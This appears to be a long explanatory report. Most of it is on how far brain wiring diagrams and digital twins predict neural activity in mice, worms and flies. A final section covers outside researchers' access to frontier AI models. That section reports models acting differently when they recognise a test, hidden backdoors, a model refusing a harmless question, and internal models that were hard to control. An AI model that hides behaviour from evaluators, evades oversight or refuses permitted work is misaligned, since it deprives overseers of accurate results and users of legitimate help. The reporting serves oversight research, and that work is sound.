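The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because incomplete axons caused some connected pairs to be counted as controls. The study did not reproduce an earlier finding that neurons in layers 2 and 3 of V1 connect preferentially if they respond to lines at the same angle. In this mouse, connected neurons in those layers preferred similar angles, but so did unconnected ones. Ding and colleagues suspect that this patch of V1 happens to favour certain angles, which is a risk of studying one patch in one animal.

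The data can't show whether similar neurons tend to form synapses or whether synapses make neurons similar. Nobody could remove the connections from the mouse to see what they do, so Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. Like-to-like connections became more common during training, and removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This makes it plausible that such connections help a mouse to see, but the experiment tested only the artificial network.

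### The digital twin

The model that predicted the responses comes from *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025). They call it a foundation model because they trained it on a large pool of data and then adapted it to individual animals. A version fitted to one animal is called that animal's digital twin.

The model is an artificial network with four parts. One works out what reached the mouse's eye, given where the eye was pointing. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert the mouse was. A large shared core turns the video and these signals into 512 features at each position in the image. The last part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one position:

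*r*ₙ(*t*) = Σₖ *w*ₙₖ *f*ₖ(*p*ₙ, *t*)

Here *r*ₙ(*t*) is the predicted activity of neuron *n* at time *t*, *f*ₖ is the *k*-th feature, *p*ₙ is the position neuron *n* responds to, and *w*ₙₖ is its weight on that feature. Ding and colleagues compared the position (the "where") and the weights (the "what").

Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze it and fitted the other three parts to each new mouse. To score the model, they correlated predicted and recorded responses to videos not used to train it, then divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings, so a perfect model would score 1.

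In four new mice, models with the shared core exceeded a median score of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data per mouse, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with stimuli absent from all the training data, such as moving dots and drifting striped patches. For the patches, 16 minutes of natural video was enough for a score above 0.55.

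The MICrONS mouse had an average of 42 minutes of training data per session, and its twin's median scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Squaring these scores suggests that, for a typical neuron, the twin explains roughly 34% to 58% of the variation a perfect model could predict.

The twin captures some properties much better. In three other mice, the researchers measured which angle each neuron preferred and compared it with the model's prediction. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the median difference was 4 degrees. A neuron's readout weights also carry some information about its anatomy. Using only these weights, a simple classifier correctly identified a neuron's visual area, out of four, 68% of the time (25% by chance) and its cell type, out of 11, 32% of the time (9% by chance).

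### What experiments on the twin can establish

Researchers can show the twin any number of videos, long after the mouse has died. It is useful for finding stimuli that a neuron should respond to, or for estimating a property that there was no time to measure. These results remain predictions until someone tests them in an animal. New predictions can't be tested in the MICrONS mouse, so researchers check the method in other mice. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, for example, reports checking the method in three more animals before applying the twin to the MICrONS data.

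The twin is much less informative about how the cortex produces its responses. Each simulated neuron is a separate weighted sum of the core's features, so silencing one would not affect the rest, whereas silencing a real neuron can affect thousands of others. The core's units don't correspond to particular cells either. Anyone can download the twin and read every value in it, but those values describe a network that imitates the mouse's responses.

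*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examined those inner parts by showing the model drifting stripes and other moving patterns. Its early layers contained a group of units that responded strongly to everything, which has no counterpart in the retina. A later stage, in which activity feeds back on itself, looked most like V1. The readout then matched the recordings by combining many specialised features in a way that did not look biological. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the model is only a "partial digital twin". *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) asks more generally whether such models capture the process that generates brain activity or just one of many functions that fit it.

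### How much of a brain this is

In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues describe MICrONS as a first draft of that experiment. They say finishing it would require completely traced axons and recordings that show single spikes from most of the cells. The block is about 0.2% of one mouse's brain by volume. The recordings include no inhibitory neurons, and software alone traced most of the cells.

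The closest human equivalent is a sample of temporal cortex published in 2024. Bae and colleagues give it around 16,000 neurons and 130 million synapses, although the 2024 paper gives about 150 million synapses. The sample measures up to 3 by 2 millimetres, which is enough to include every layer of the cortex, but it is only 0.15 millimetres thick, so many of the neurons' branches are cut off. The initial release had 104 proofread cells, and there are no recordings of the neurons' activity. The sample is useful for studying the shapes of human cells and synapses, but it contains only about one in five million of the neurons in a human brain and shows very little of any human circuit.

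### What researchers have found since

Much of the later work concerns which features of the wiring need a special explanation. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, published in June 2026, attributes departures from random wiring to each neuron being one continuous object in space. An axon that reaches one cell can easily reach that cell's neighbours too, so connections can cluster even if they don't depend on what the neurons do. Ding and colleagues' near misses were meant to control for this kind of effect.

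Other results link wiring to function. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that connections in layers 2 and 3 of V1 reflect a hierarchy of invariance (how much an image can change without changing a neuron's response). *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the positions, connections and responses of matched neurons to constrain artificial networks.

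Proofreading of the MICrONS dataset continues. MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* lists longer tracings for 250 cells and axons among the additions, and MICrONS Explorer (2026) added newly proofread cells in June 2026. A second dataset, V1 Deep Dive, also combines calcium imaging with electron microscopy in the primary visual cortex (V1). *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* takes connection probabilities from V1 Deep Dive, because that dataset covers only V1, and the number of synapses per connection from MICrONS, because more of its cells have been extensively proofread.

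## What a wiring diagram leaves out: synaptic strengths, chemistry and cause

Even a perfectly proofread connectome would not contain the equivalent of an artificial network's weights. It might show that two neurons meet at ten synapses, but not how strongly those synapses act, how the receiving neuron responds, or how much both depend on the animal's state. Neuroscientists can estimate some of this from images, but they need experiments on living tissue for the rest. An experiment on worms suggests that the missing information matters a great deal, although models of the fly have predicted a surprising amount without it.

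### Why the number and size of synapses are not enough

To measure a synapse's strength, experimenters make the sending neuron spike and record the change in the receiving neuron's voltage, called a postsynaptic potential. Larger synapses tend to cause larger changes. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, note that synapse size and cell type together predict a substantial fraction of the variation in this response, but only for some classes of synapse. Two synapses can look the same under an electron microscope even though one is active and the other silent. They may differ in their receptors, the proteins that detect the sender's chemical signal, or in how well those receptors line up with where the sender releases it.

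Whether an input makes the receiving neuron spike also depends partly on that neuron's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. Neurons differ in the number, kinds and locations of these channels, so the same ten synapses could have a large effect on one cell and almost none on another.

A wiring diagram can leave it unclear whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Software can often infer from images which signalling chemical a neuron releases, but Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, point out that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory ones. In their example from the worm, a neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein that acts as a signal.

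Connections also change over time. Neuromodulators can strengthen some of a circuit's connections and weaken others, so one wiring diagram can support several working circuits. Learning causes longer-lasting changes in strength. A connectome comes from tissue fixed at one moment, and some of the chemical state that set the strengths at that moment may not survive the animal's death.

### Different settings, the same rhythm

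Adjusting a model until it matches a circuit's recorded activity can fail to recover the missing numbers. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed why in their 2004 paper *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They simulated many versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the crustacean stomach, varying the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its neurons. Very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm, so someone who recorded only the rhythm could not tell which settings had produced it. Modellers call such a problem underdetermined.

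A neuron with two inputs is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose its response is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and the two inputs always rise and fall together, so that *x*₁ = *x*₂ = *x*. Then *y* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*. Weights of 1 and 9 fit the recording exactly as well as weights of 5 and 5, and another year of the same recording would still reveal only that they add up to 10. An experimenter who silences the first input sees *y* = *w*₂*x* and can read off the second weight immediately.

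More recording helps in some cases. A new stimulus might make the two inputs' activity differ, which would let researchers estimate their weights separately without intervening. Recording more neurons also rules out some apparent connections, since two neurons may be active together only because an unrecorded third neuron drives both. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) cites Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar's finding that connectivity alone often leaves a network's activity undetermined, but that adding recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine it.

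Recordings can't distinguish between parameter settings that produce the same activity under every condition tested. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and call for data from targeted perturbations, which are experiments that activate, silence or change part of a network. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining perturbations with the fly's wiring diagram to estimate how strongly neurons affect one another. The method is designed to give sound estimates even when unrecorded neurons influence the ones under study.

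### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The most thorough test of how well wiring predicts causal effects comes from *C. elegans*. Randi and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to light and show their activity by calcium imaging. Every 30 seconds they stimulated a single neuron with a two-photon laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and watched how the other neurons in the head responded. Coloured labels let them identify the same neuron in different worms. They recorded from 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and pooled the results.

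The atlas covers 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 ordered pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. This is a lower bound on the number of real effects. Many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for identifying pairs with no effect. About 11% of the reliable effects were inhibitory, which is probably also an underestimate, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

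The results broadly agreed with the connectome. Directly wired neurons were the most likely to affect each other, and the likelihood fell as the shortest wired path between neurons grew longer. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no effect.

A signal can travel from one neuron to another through other neurons, so counting direct synapses is not a fair test of the connectome. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, taking the strengths from synapse counts, the signs from gene expression, and the timing from common assumptions. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses, but across all pairs the model was less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

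The researchers then adjusted the strengths and signs of the simulation's existing connections to best fit their measurements, without adding new connections. The fit improved but remained poor. Wrong strengths and signs were therefore unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, although the simulation was simple and some of the mismatch may come from its other assumptions.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides and other chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of effective connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

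A neuron called RID is the clearest case. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, often as quickly as pairs joined by synapses.

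These results may not fully apply to larger brains. Diffusion is quick across a worm's head but could be too slow or weak over longer distances, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge. Their worms were also held still, and the added genes made them much less active than normal worms even when they were free to move. But the atlas predicted which neurons are active together in unstimulated worms better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did, so it captures something about normal activity that the wiring diagram misses.

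Three years later, in September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* described the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour in the worm as unresolved, though it noted that some features of the wiring predict how the worm's movement circuits are organised. Modellers now use the atlas as a benchmark. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a simulated map of responses with the measured one.

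### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

The strongest evidence that wiring can predict activity comes from the fly. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with one unit for each of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They connected the units as in the fly and set each of the 1.5 million weights by a simple rule:

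*w* = *s* × *a* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, *s* is +1 or −1 depending on whether the connection excites or inhibits, and *a* is the strength of a single synapse. The connectome supplies *n*, and gene expression data supply *s*. The value of *a* is unknown, but the researchers assumed it is the same for every connection from one cell type to another. They also assumed that neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a response speed. This left 734 unknown numbers: 604 synaptic strengths, 65 resting voltages and 65 speeds, with one cell type counted as two. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million unknown numbers.

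The researchers found the 734 numbers by training the network to judge how each part of a scene was moving in clips from an animated film. The training used no recordings of neural activity. They repeated it to get 50 models with the same wiring, then compared the models' responses with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

The median prediction across models was correct for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established whether the cell responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The models also identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones. Among their errors, the best group of models predicted the wrong response to a brief flash in a cell type called Tm4.

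Models with the fly's wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the preference for light or dark well, but they needed training to predict sensitivity to the direction of motion well.

After training, the 50 models fell into three groups that differed in the response of T4c, a subtype of T4 that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group, preferred downward motion in the second and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did only 0.4% better than the group with the direction reversed. One biological measurement, the direction T4c prefers, settles much more of what the wiring leaves open. Models with the correct T4c response also have the correct responses in two of its input types, Mi4 and Mi9.

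Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that the method works partly because each neuron connects to only a small share of the others. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treating one network as the brain and training a second with the same wiring but unknown connection strengths. The median correlation between the responses of matching units was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the second network also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Even rough measurements of strength would therefore be valuable, especially for densely connected circuits.

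### A whole fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made much cruder assumptions about a much larger network. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the female fly's brain and applied the same simple rules to each. Every incoming spike raises or lowers a neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses that deliver it, the voltage drifts back towards rest, and the neuron spikes if it reaches a threshold. The only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse. No neuron fires until the simulation stimulates some of them, and with the published values, a resting neuron needs input through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to spike.

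To study feeding, the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. A motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, became active in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled.

In a broader test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no such effect also triggered extension. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that triggered extension, with only one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without this screen.

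Some of the model's correct predictions required more than following the connections with the most synapses. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and calcium imaging confirmed this. The second group also seems to excite neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron.

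The failures are consistent with the worm results. The model made mistakes about inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a silent cell has no effect. It also made mistakes about a neuron that probably signals with neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly wherever such signals or constant background inhibition matter. A worm's nervous system may also be harder to simulate than a fly's reflexes, since most worm neurons don't spike. The atlas also tested nearly the whole head, whereas Shiu and colleagues concentrated on two circuits with well-understood inputs and outputs.

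*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends the model to the nerve cord, for a total of 172,433 neurons, without changing any of the earlier model's parameters. In one experiment, the researchers let dopamine weaken certain synapses while a simulated fly foraged, and the fly learned to turn away from an odour. Keeping the old parameters makes this a stronger test than retuning the model for each new behaviour.

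### Later tests of the fly models

Dhawan examined the 50 visual models in October 2026 and found that the circuit often works differently from one model to another. Silencing T4 and T5 almost abolished the ability to detect motion in 40 models but did less damage in the other ten. The models also failed to reproduce a known illusion, in which real flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated brightness gradients. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 models would signal motion in the same direction as the flies turn. Only three did so for each version of the pattern, and none did so for both.

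The models did reproduce another illusion, but only at some speeds. In this illusion, motion seems to reverse when the pattern's contrast flips at each step. Ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task, with none of the fly's wiring, also reproduced it, so this is weak evidence that a model works like a fly.

It is also uncertain whether task performance can identify the right model. Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower error tended to have more realistic responses (correlation 0.60). Dhawan cites a 2026 study by Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained the models and found that similar performance did not reliably identify the realistic ones.

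Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that modellers often adjust the unknown parameters until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled version. This biases the comparison in favour of the real wiring. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test may have the same problem, since the shuffled networks apparently kept the synaptic strength chosen for the real one.

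Liu tested the effect in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours. One set of real connections scored 9 percentage points higher than a shuffled set at remembering odours, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only parameters consistent with biological measurements, the real wiring scored 9 points lower. The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. At about 44%, the share that imaging suggests, the model with real wiring could not learn at all, whereas real flies do, so the model must be missing something.

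Other conclusions held regardless of which parameters Liu chose. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the fly's internal compass needed its real wiring to hold a direction. Errors in the wiring diagram can also matter. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of the compass can differ about as much as two flies do, enough to break models trained on one of them.

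### Stimulating and recording with one probe

In mammals, experimenters are still far from stimulating neurons one by one across a whole brain. In June, *Neuropixels Opto* (Lakunina, Socha and colleagues, 2026) described a silicon probe that combines optogenetic stimulation with large-scale recording. The probe has 960 recording sites, 384 of which can record at once. Lasers outside the brain send light through tiny channels in the shank to two sets of 14 emitters, one blue and one red, spaced 100 micrometres apart. Earlier devices often put the light sources themselves in the brain, where they could heat the tissue.

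The two colours let researchers control two kinds of neuron in the same animal, if each kind makes a protein sensitive to a different colour. In mouse visual cortex, one emitter activated neurons over about 150 micrometres of depth. A sphere of cortex with that diameter contains roughly 200 neurons, so the probe targets small groups instead of single cells. The true spread may be larger, because the probe can detect only nearby neurons.

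Another experiment shows what stimulation adds to recording. The researchers made inhibitory neurons in the cortex sensitive to red light. When they switched on an emitter, neurons with the narrow spikes typical of inhibitory cells mostly fired more, while other neurons nearby fired less. Recording alone might have shown that the two groups tend to be active at different times. Because the researchers chose when to activate the first group, they could attribute the second group's drop in firing to it.

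The probe can also identify cell types. If only one type makes the light-sensitive protein, neurons that reliably spike within 8 milliseconds of a flash are probably of that type. Lakunina and colleagues identified 261 neurons this way in 26 mice. In The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures*, Ilana Witten of Princeton, who was not involved in the work, says that to understand how a circuit computes, "you need to both perturb and record".

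The probe is still a prototype. Only one emitter of each colour can be on at a time, and strong blue light leaks from emitters that should be off. Manufacturing takes about 740 steps, compared with about 400 for earlier Neuropixels probes. The more basic limit is that brain tissue scatters light, so no emitter can affect only a sharply defined volume.

Even with perfect aim, testing each of the 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain once would take 48 days at the worm experiment's pace of one neuron every 30 seconds. Testing a mouse's 70 million would take 67 years. A single pass would also not show how the effects depend on the animal's state or on combinations of neurons.

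### A compiler from tissue to working parameters

In March 2026, Kording and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, proposed avoiding most of this work by predicting the missing parameters from images. They compare their system to a compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Their paper is a plan for building the system, which does not exist yet.

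The compiler would take as input a detailed image of brain tissue with labels for many kinds of molecule, along with information about the animal and its condition. Expansion microscopy can already provide such labels. The output would be the numbers a simulation needs, such as how strongly and quickly each synapse acts, how it changes with use, and how each part of a neuron responds to current. Because images will never fully determine these numbers, the compiler would give a range of likely values for each, with different ranges for different neuromodulatory states.

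A machine-learning system could learn to predict how a piece of tissue responds to stimulation or drugs by analyzing images of the tissue. To train it, researchers would need to measure the responses of living tissue under controlled conditions, then image the same tissue with molecular labels. Kording and colleagues estimate that the training examples would have to cover hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several conditions. The system might predict the responses directly from the images, or it might first extract features such as receptor counts and feed them into a conventional model of a neuron.

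The plan depends on anatomical imaging improving much faster than recording. Kording and colleagues list estimates that a dollar bought about 1 billion voxels of expansion microscopy in 2015 and 100 billion in 2024, a hundredfold increase. Over those nine years, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes would have grown about 2.4-fold if it doubled every seven years, or 5.7-fold at Mineault's faster rate of doubling every 3.6 years.

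This comparison mixes different kinds of measure. Voxels per dollar measures cost, while the number of neurons recorded at once measures scale. The microscopes on the list also differ in resolution and in what they can show. The estimates are accurate only to the nearest power of ten and leave out the cost of proofreading. But the gap is wide enough that the conclusion is probably right. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, likewise expects that it will become common to know far more about a nervous system's structure than its function. Seung used wiring alone to predict that six types of neuron in the fly help it see shapes.

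Kording and colleagues argue that the compiler need not be held back by slow recording, because it would learn about components instead of whole circuits. Once it could predict how a certain kind of synapse behaves, researchers could apply it to every synapse of that kind in a brain that nobody had recorded. The paired data needed to train it do not yet exist, as Kording and colleagues acknowledge. MICrONS matched activity to wiring, but without the molecular labels or controlled stimulation that a compiler would need.

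The same paper lists many reasons the plan might fail. A receptor can be present without working, and fixed tissue may not preserve the chemical changes that determine a synapse's current strength. A compiler trained on one species or brain area may not work on another. Small errors in millions of parameters could add up. Artificial networks usually tolerate slightly inaccurate weights, but nobody knows whether simulated brains would. Kording and colleagues expect that researchers would have to correct the finished simulation against recordings of the whole circuit, so the compiler would reduce the need for recording without removing it.

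They propose the retina as a first test, because experimenters can control the light that enters it, record the spikes that leave it, and identify most of its cells. They would judge the compiler by whether it predicts the effects of drugs and stimulation absent from its training data, and they accept that if it fails in the retina, the whole programme fails. *C. elegans* is another candidate, since researchers could check whether molecular labels improve on predictions from the connectome alone. Randi and colleagues' atlas would be a hard benchmark, because a model limited to the worm's synapses matched it poorly even with freely chosen weights. To do better, the compiler would probably have to infer from the labels which neurons release peptides and which can detect them.

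## What outside researchers can see of frontier AI models

The numbers that Kording and colleagues hope to estimate from brain tissue are already in an artificial network's files, but most people who study frontier models can't open those files. Their observations depend on what the company's interface returns.

### From a chat window to the weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities:

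*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The model then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, and repeats the process. Someone using a chat window sees only the chosen tokens. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary of it.

Some programming interfaces return the probabilities too, usually as logarithms. This saves a lot of work when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to some question. A researcher who can only read the answers has to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes", while one who can read the probability has to ask only once.

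Some companies let outsiders fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the released version doesn't normally display, but it doesn't show researchers what happens inside the model. To see that, they need the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal value would affect the output. Olah's optimised images depend on gradients, so researchers can't make them through a chat window.

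### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these possibilities into three levels. The levels are meant for outside evaluators, who test a company's models for dangerous abilities but don't work for the company. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
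|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | send inputs and read outputs and written reasoning, including from versions with fewer safeguards and from earlier stages of training | outline of the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests | at least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | fine-tune the model, read probabilities, see how safety filters respond | how the company ran its internal tests | at least 20 business days |
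| AL3 (white-box) | read and change all activations, read gradients, fine-tune towards any objective | detailed contents of the training data, full reports of internal tests | more than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives more access than ordinary customers have, since they can't use a model before its release or choose a version with fewer safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies today.

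Not everyone uses the labels the same way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but puts the model's full written reasoning in AL2 rather than AL1. So when a company promises "AL1 access", evaluators may or may not get to see that reasoning.

Outside evaluators often got less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that two groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They also found no public case of an outside evaluator getting white-box access to a closed model, though they relied on published information and may have missed private arrangements. Researchers had already called for more access. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager set out what access researchers needed, and in 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues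 argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit.

More documents or more time can't fully make up for limited access to a model's internals. Even with the entire training dataset, an evaluator might find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers) because there are too many possible inputs to try. An evaluator who can read the model's activations has a better chance of finding it.

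### Reading every value in an open-weight model

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, shows how much white-box access provides. Anyone can download its weights, and Moonshot has published its dimensions. Excluding the part that handles images, the model passes each token through 61 layers. In each layer, 64 attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a second stage transforms the result. In 60 of the layers, this second stage has 384 small networks called experts, plus one more that processes every token. The model uses eight of the 384 for any given token.

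Each expert has three tables of weights, with 7,168 × 2,048 numbers in each:

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million weights per expert

385 experts × 60 layers × 44 million ≈ 1.02 trillion weights

The attention heads, the first layer and the vocabulary tables add about 9 billion, for a total of roughly 1.03 trillion.

The main activations for each token are these:

| Activations | Calculation | Values per token |
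|---|---|---|
| State passed on by each layer | 7,168 × 61 | 437,248 |
| Outputs of the attention heads | 64 × 128 × 61 | 499,712 |
| Units inside the nine experts in use | 9 × 2,048 × 60 | 1,105,920 |
| Units inside the first layer's second stage | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| Total | | 2,061,312 |

At two bytes per value, that is about 4 megabytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. This total excludes the attention patterns, which record how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. They add 3,904 values for every earlier token.

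Someone who reads only the model's answer learns at most 17.3 bits per token, because the model picks each token from 163,840 possibilities. The activations in the table take up 33 million bits, about two million times as many. Much of the information in them is redundant, so a researcher with white-box access doesn't learn two million times as much.

Open weights also have limits. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K2.5 takes up about 500 gigabytes, so running it requires a server with several expensive chips. Moonshot has not released the training data, so although users have AL3 access to the network, they might know less about its training than an AL1 evaluator would.

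The more serious limit is that open-weight models are not the most capable ones. In December 2026 the best of them are Chinese and trail the best public closed models by some months. They are further behind the companies' internal models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, predicts that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, which adds to the open-weight models' lag. Researchers can use Kimi K2.5 to study how language models work in general, but they can't assume that a behaviour they don't find in it is also absent from a stronger model.

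### Awareness of being tested

One such behaviour is recognising a test. A model that does this might behave better in the test than in real use, which would make the results misleading. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), published with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer deal with this problem through black-box access. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that the o3 model took covert actions about 13% of the time in ordinary tests, but 24% of the time when its reasoning contained no mention of being tested.

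Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can look for such mentions, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for mentions of being tested in the model's written reasoning. If the two groups of cases don't overlap, someone who could read only the reasoning would have found about one case in nine. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into written explanations, and found signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model never mentioned it.

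These rates come from imperfect detectors, and Apollo Research does not report how often they raise false alarms. The true rate of unspoken awareness could therefore be lower than 6.5%. But nearly nine-tenths of the detections would have to be false alarms to bring it down to 0.8%, so many cases probably did not show up in the written reasoning.

The case for giving outsiders this access is less direct, because Anthropic's own staff made the discovery and published it. Outsiders would independently check such findings, including those a company might prefer not to publish. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it does this kind of testing itself, but the standard is reasonable, because a company that relied on activations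 to judge its model safe can hardly argue that nobody needs them to check that judgement.

### The model access gap

Evaluators are a small group. For everyone else outside the companies, *Model access for third-parties* lists five causes of the model access gap, starting with the one its author considers most serious:

- A company may never release its best model, or may offer it only to chosen partners.
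- Staff may use a model for months before outsiders can.
- The public version may refuse requests that the internal version would answer.
- Outsiders may be unable to afford as much use as staff get, or may run into limits on how much they can use.
- Staff can fine-tune the model for their own tasks, while outsiders often can't.

The post argues that a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. Let *U*(*T*) be the factor by which the best internal model at time *T* speeds up research. If outsiders are *δ* months behind, insiders have an advantage of

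*U*(*T*) / *U*(*T* − *δ*)

This ratio stays constant when *U* grows exponentially and rises when *U* grows faster than that. In one forecast used in the post, a three-month delay gives insiders an advantage of 1.4 times in June 2028 (2.8 against 2) and 20 times in May 2029 (1,700 against 84). These figures are speculative, though the general pattern does not depend on them. According to the post, they probably overstate the gap, because they concern software research and many outsiders do other kinds of work.

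The post is mainly about using models to do research. One commenter points out that studying the models themselves requires other kinds of access, such as fine-tuning and reading activations. This difference matters for the comparison with brains because a biologist who uses a chatbot to analyse data loses little if the activations are hidden, whereas an interpretability researcher can't work without them.

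Several commenters disagreed with the post's prediction that safeguards would be a minor obstacle. One wrote that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for their research on controlling AI, and another wrote that Anthropic's Fable model had refused to discuss whether the human brain is undertrained. According to the comments, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions, while Apollo Research had no equivalent access to Fable.

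Non-release has since become a more immediate prospect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about these models. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

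The sources are anonymous but numerous, and some of the evidence is public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

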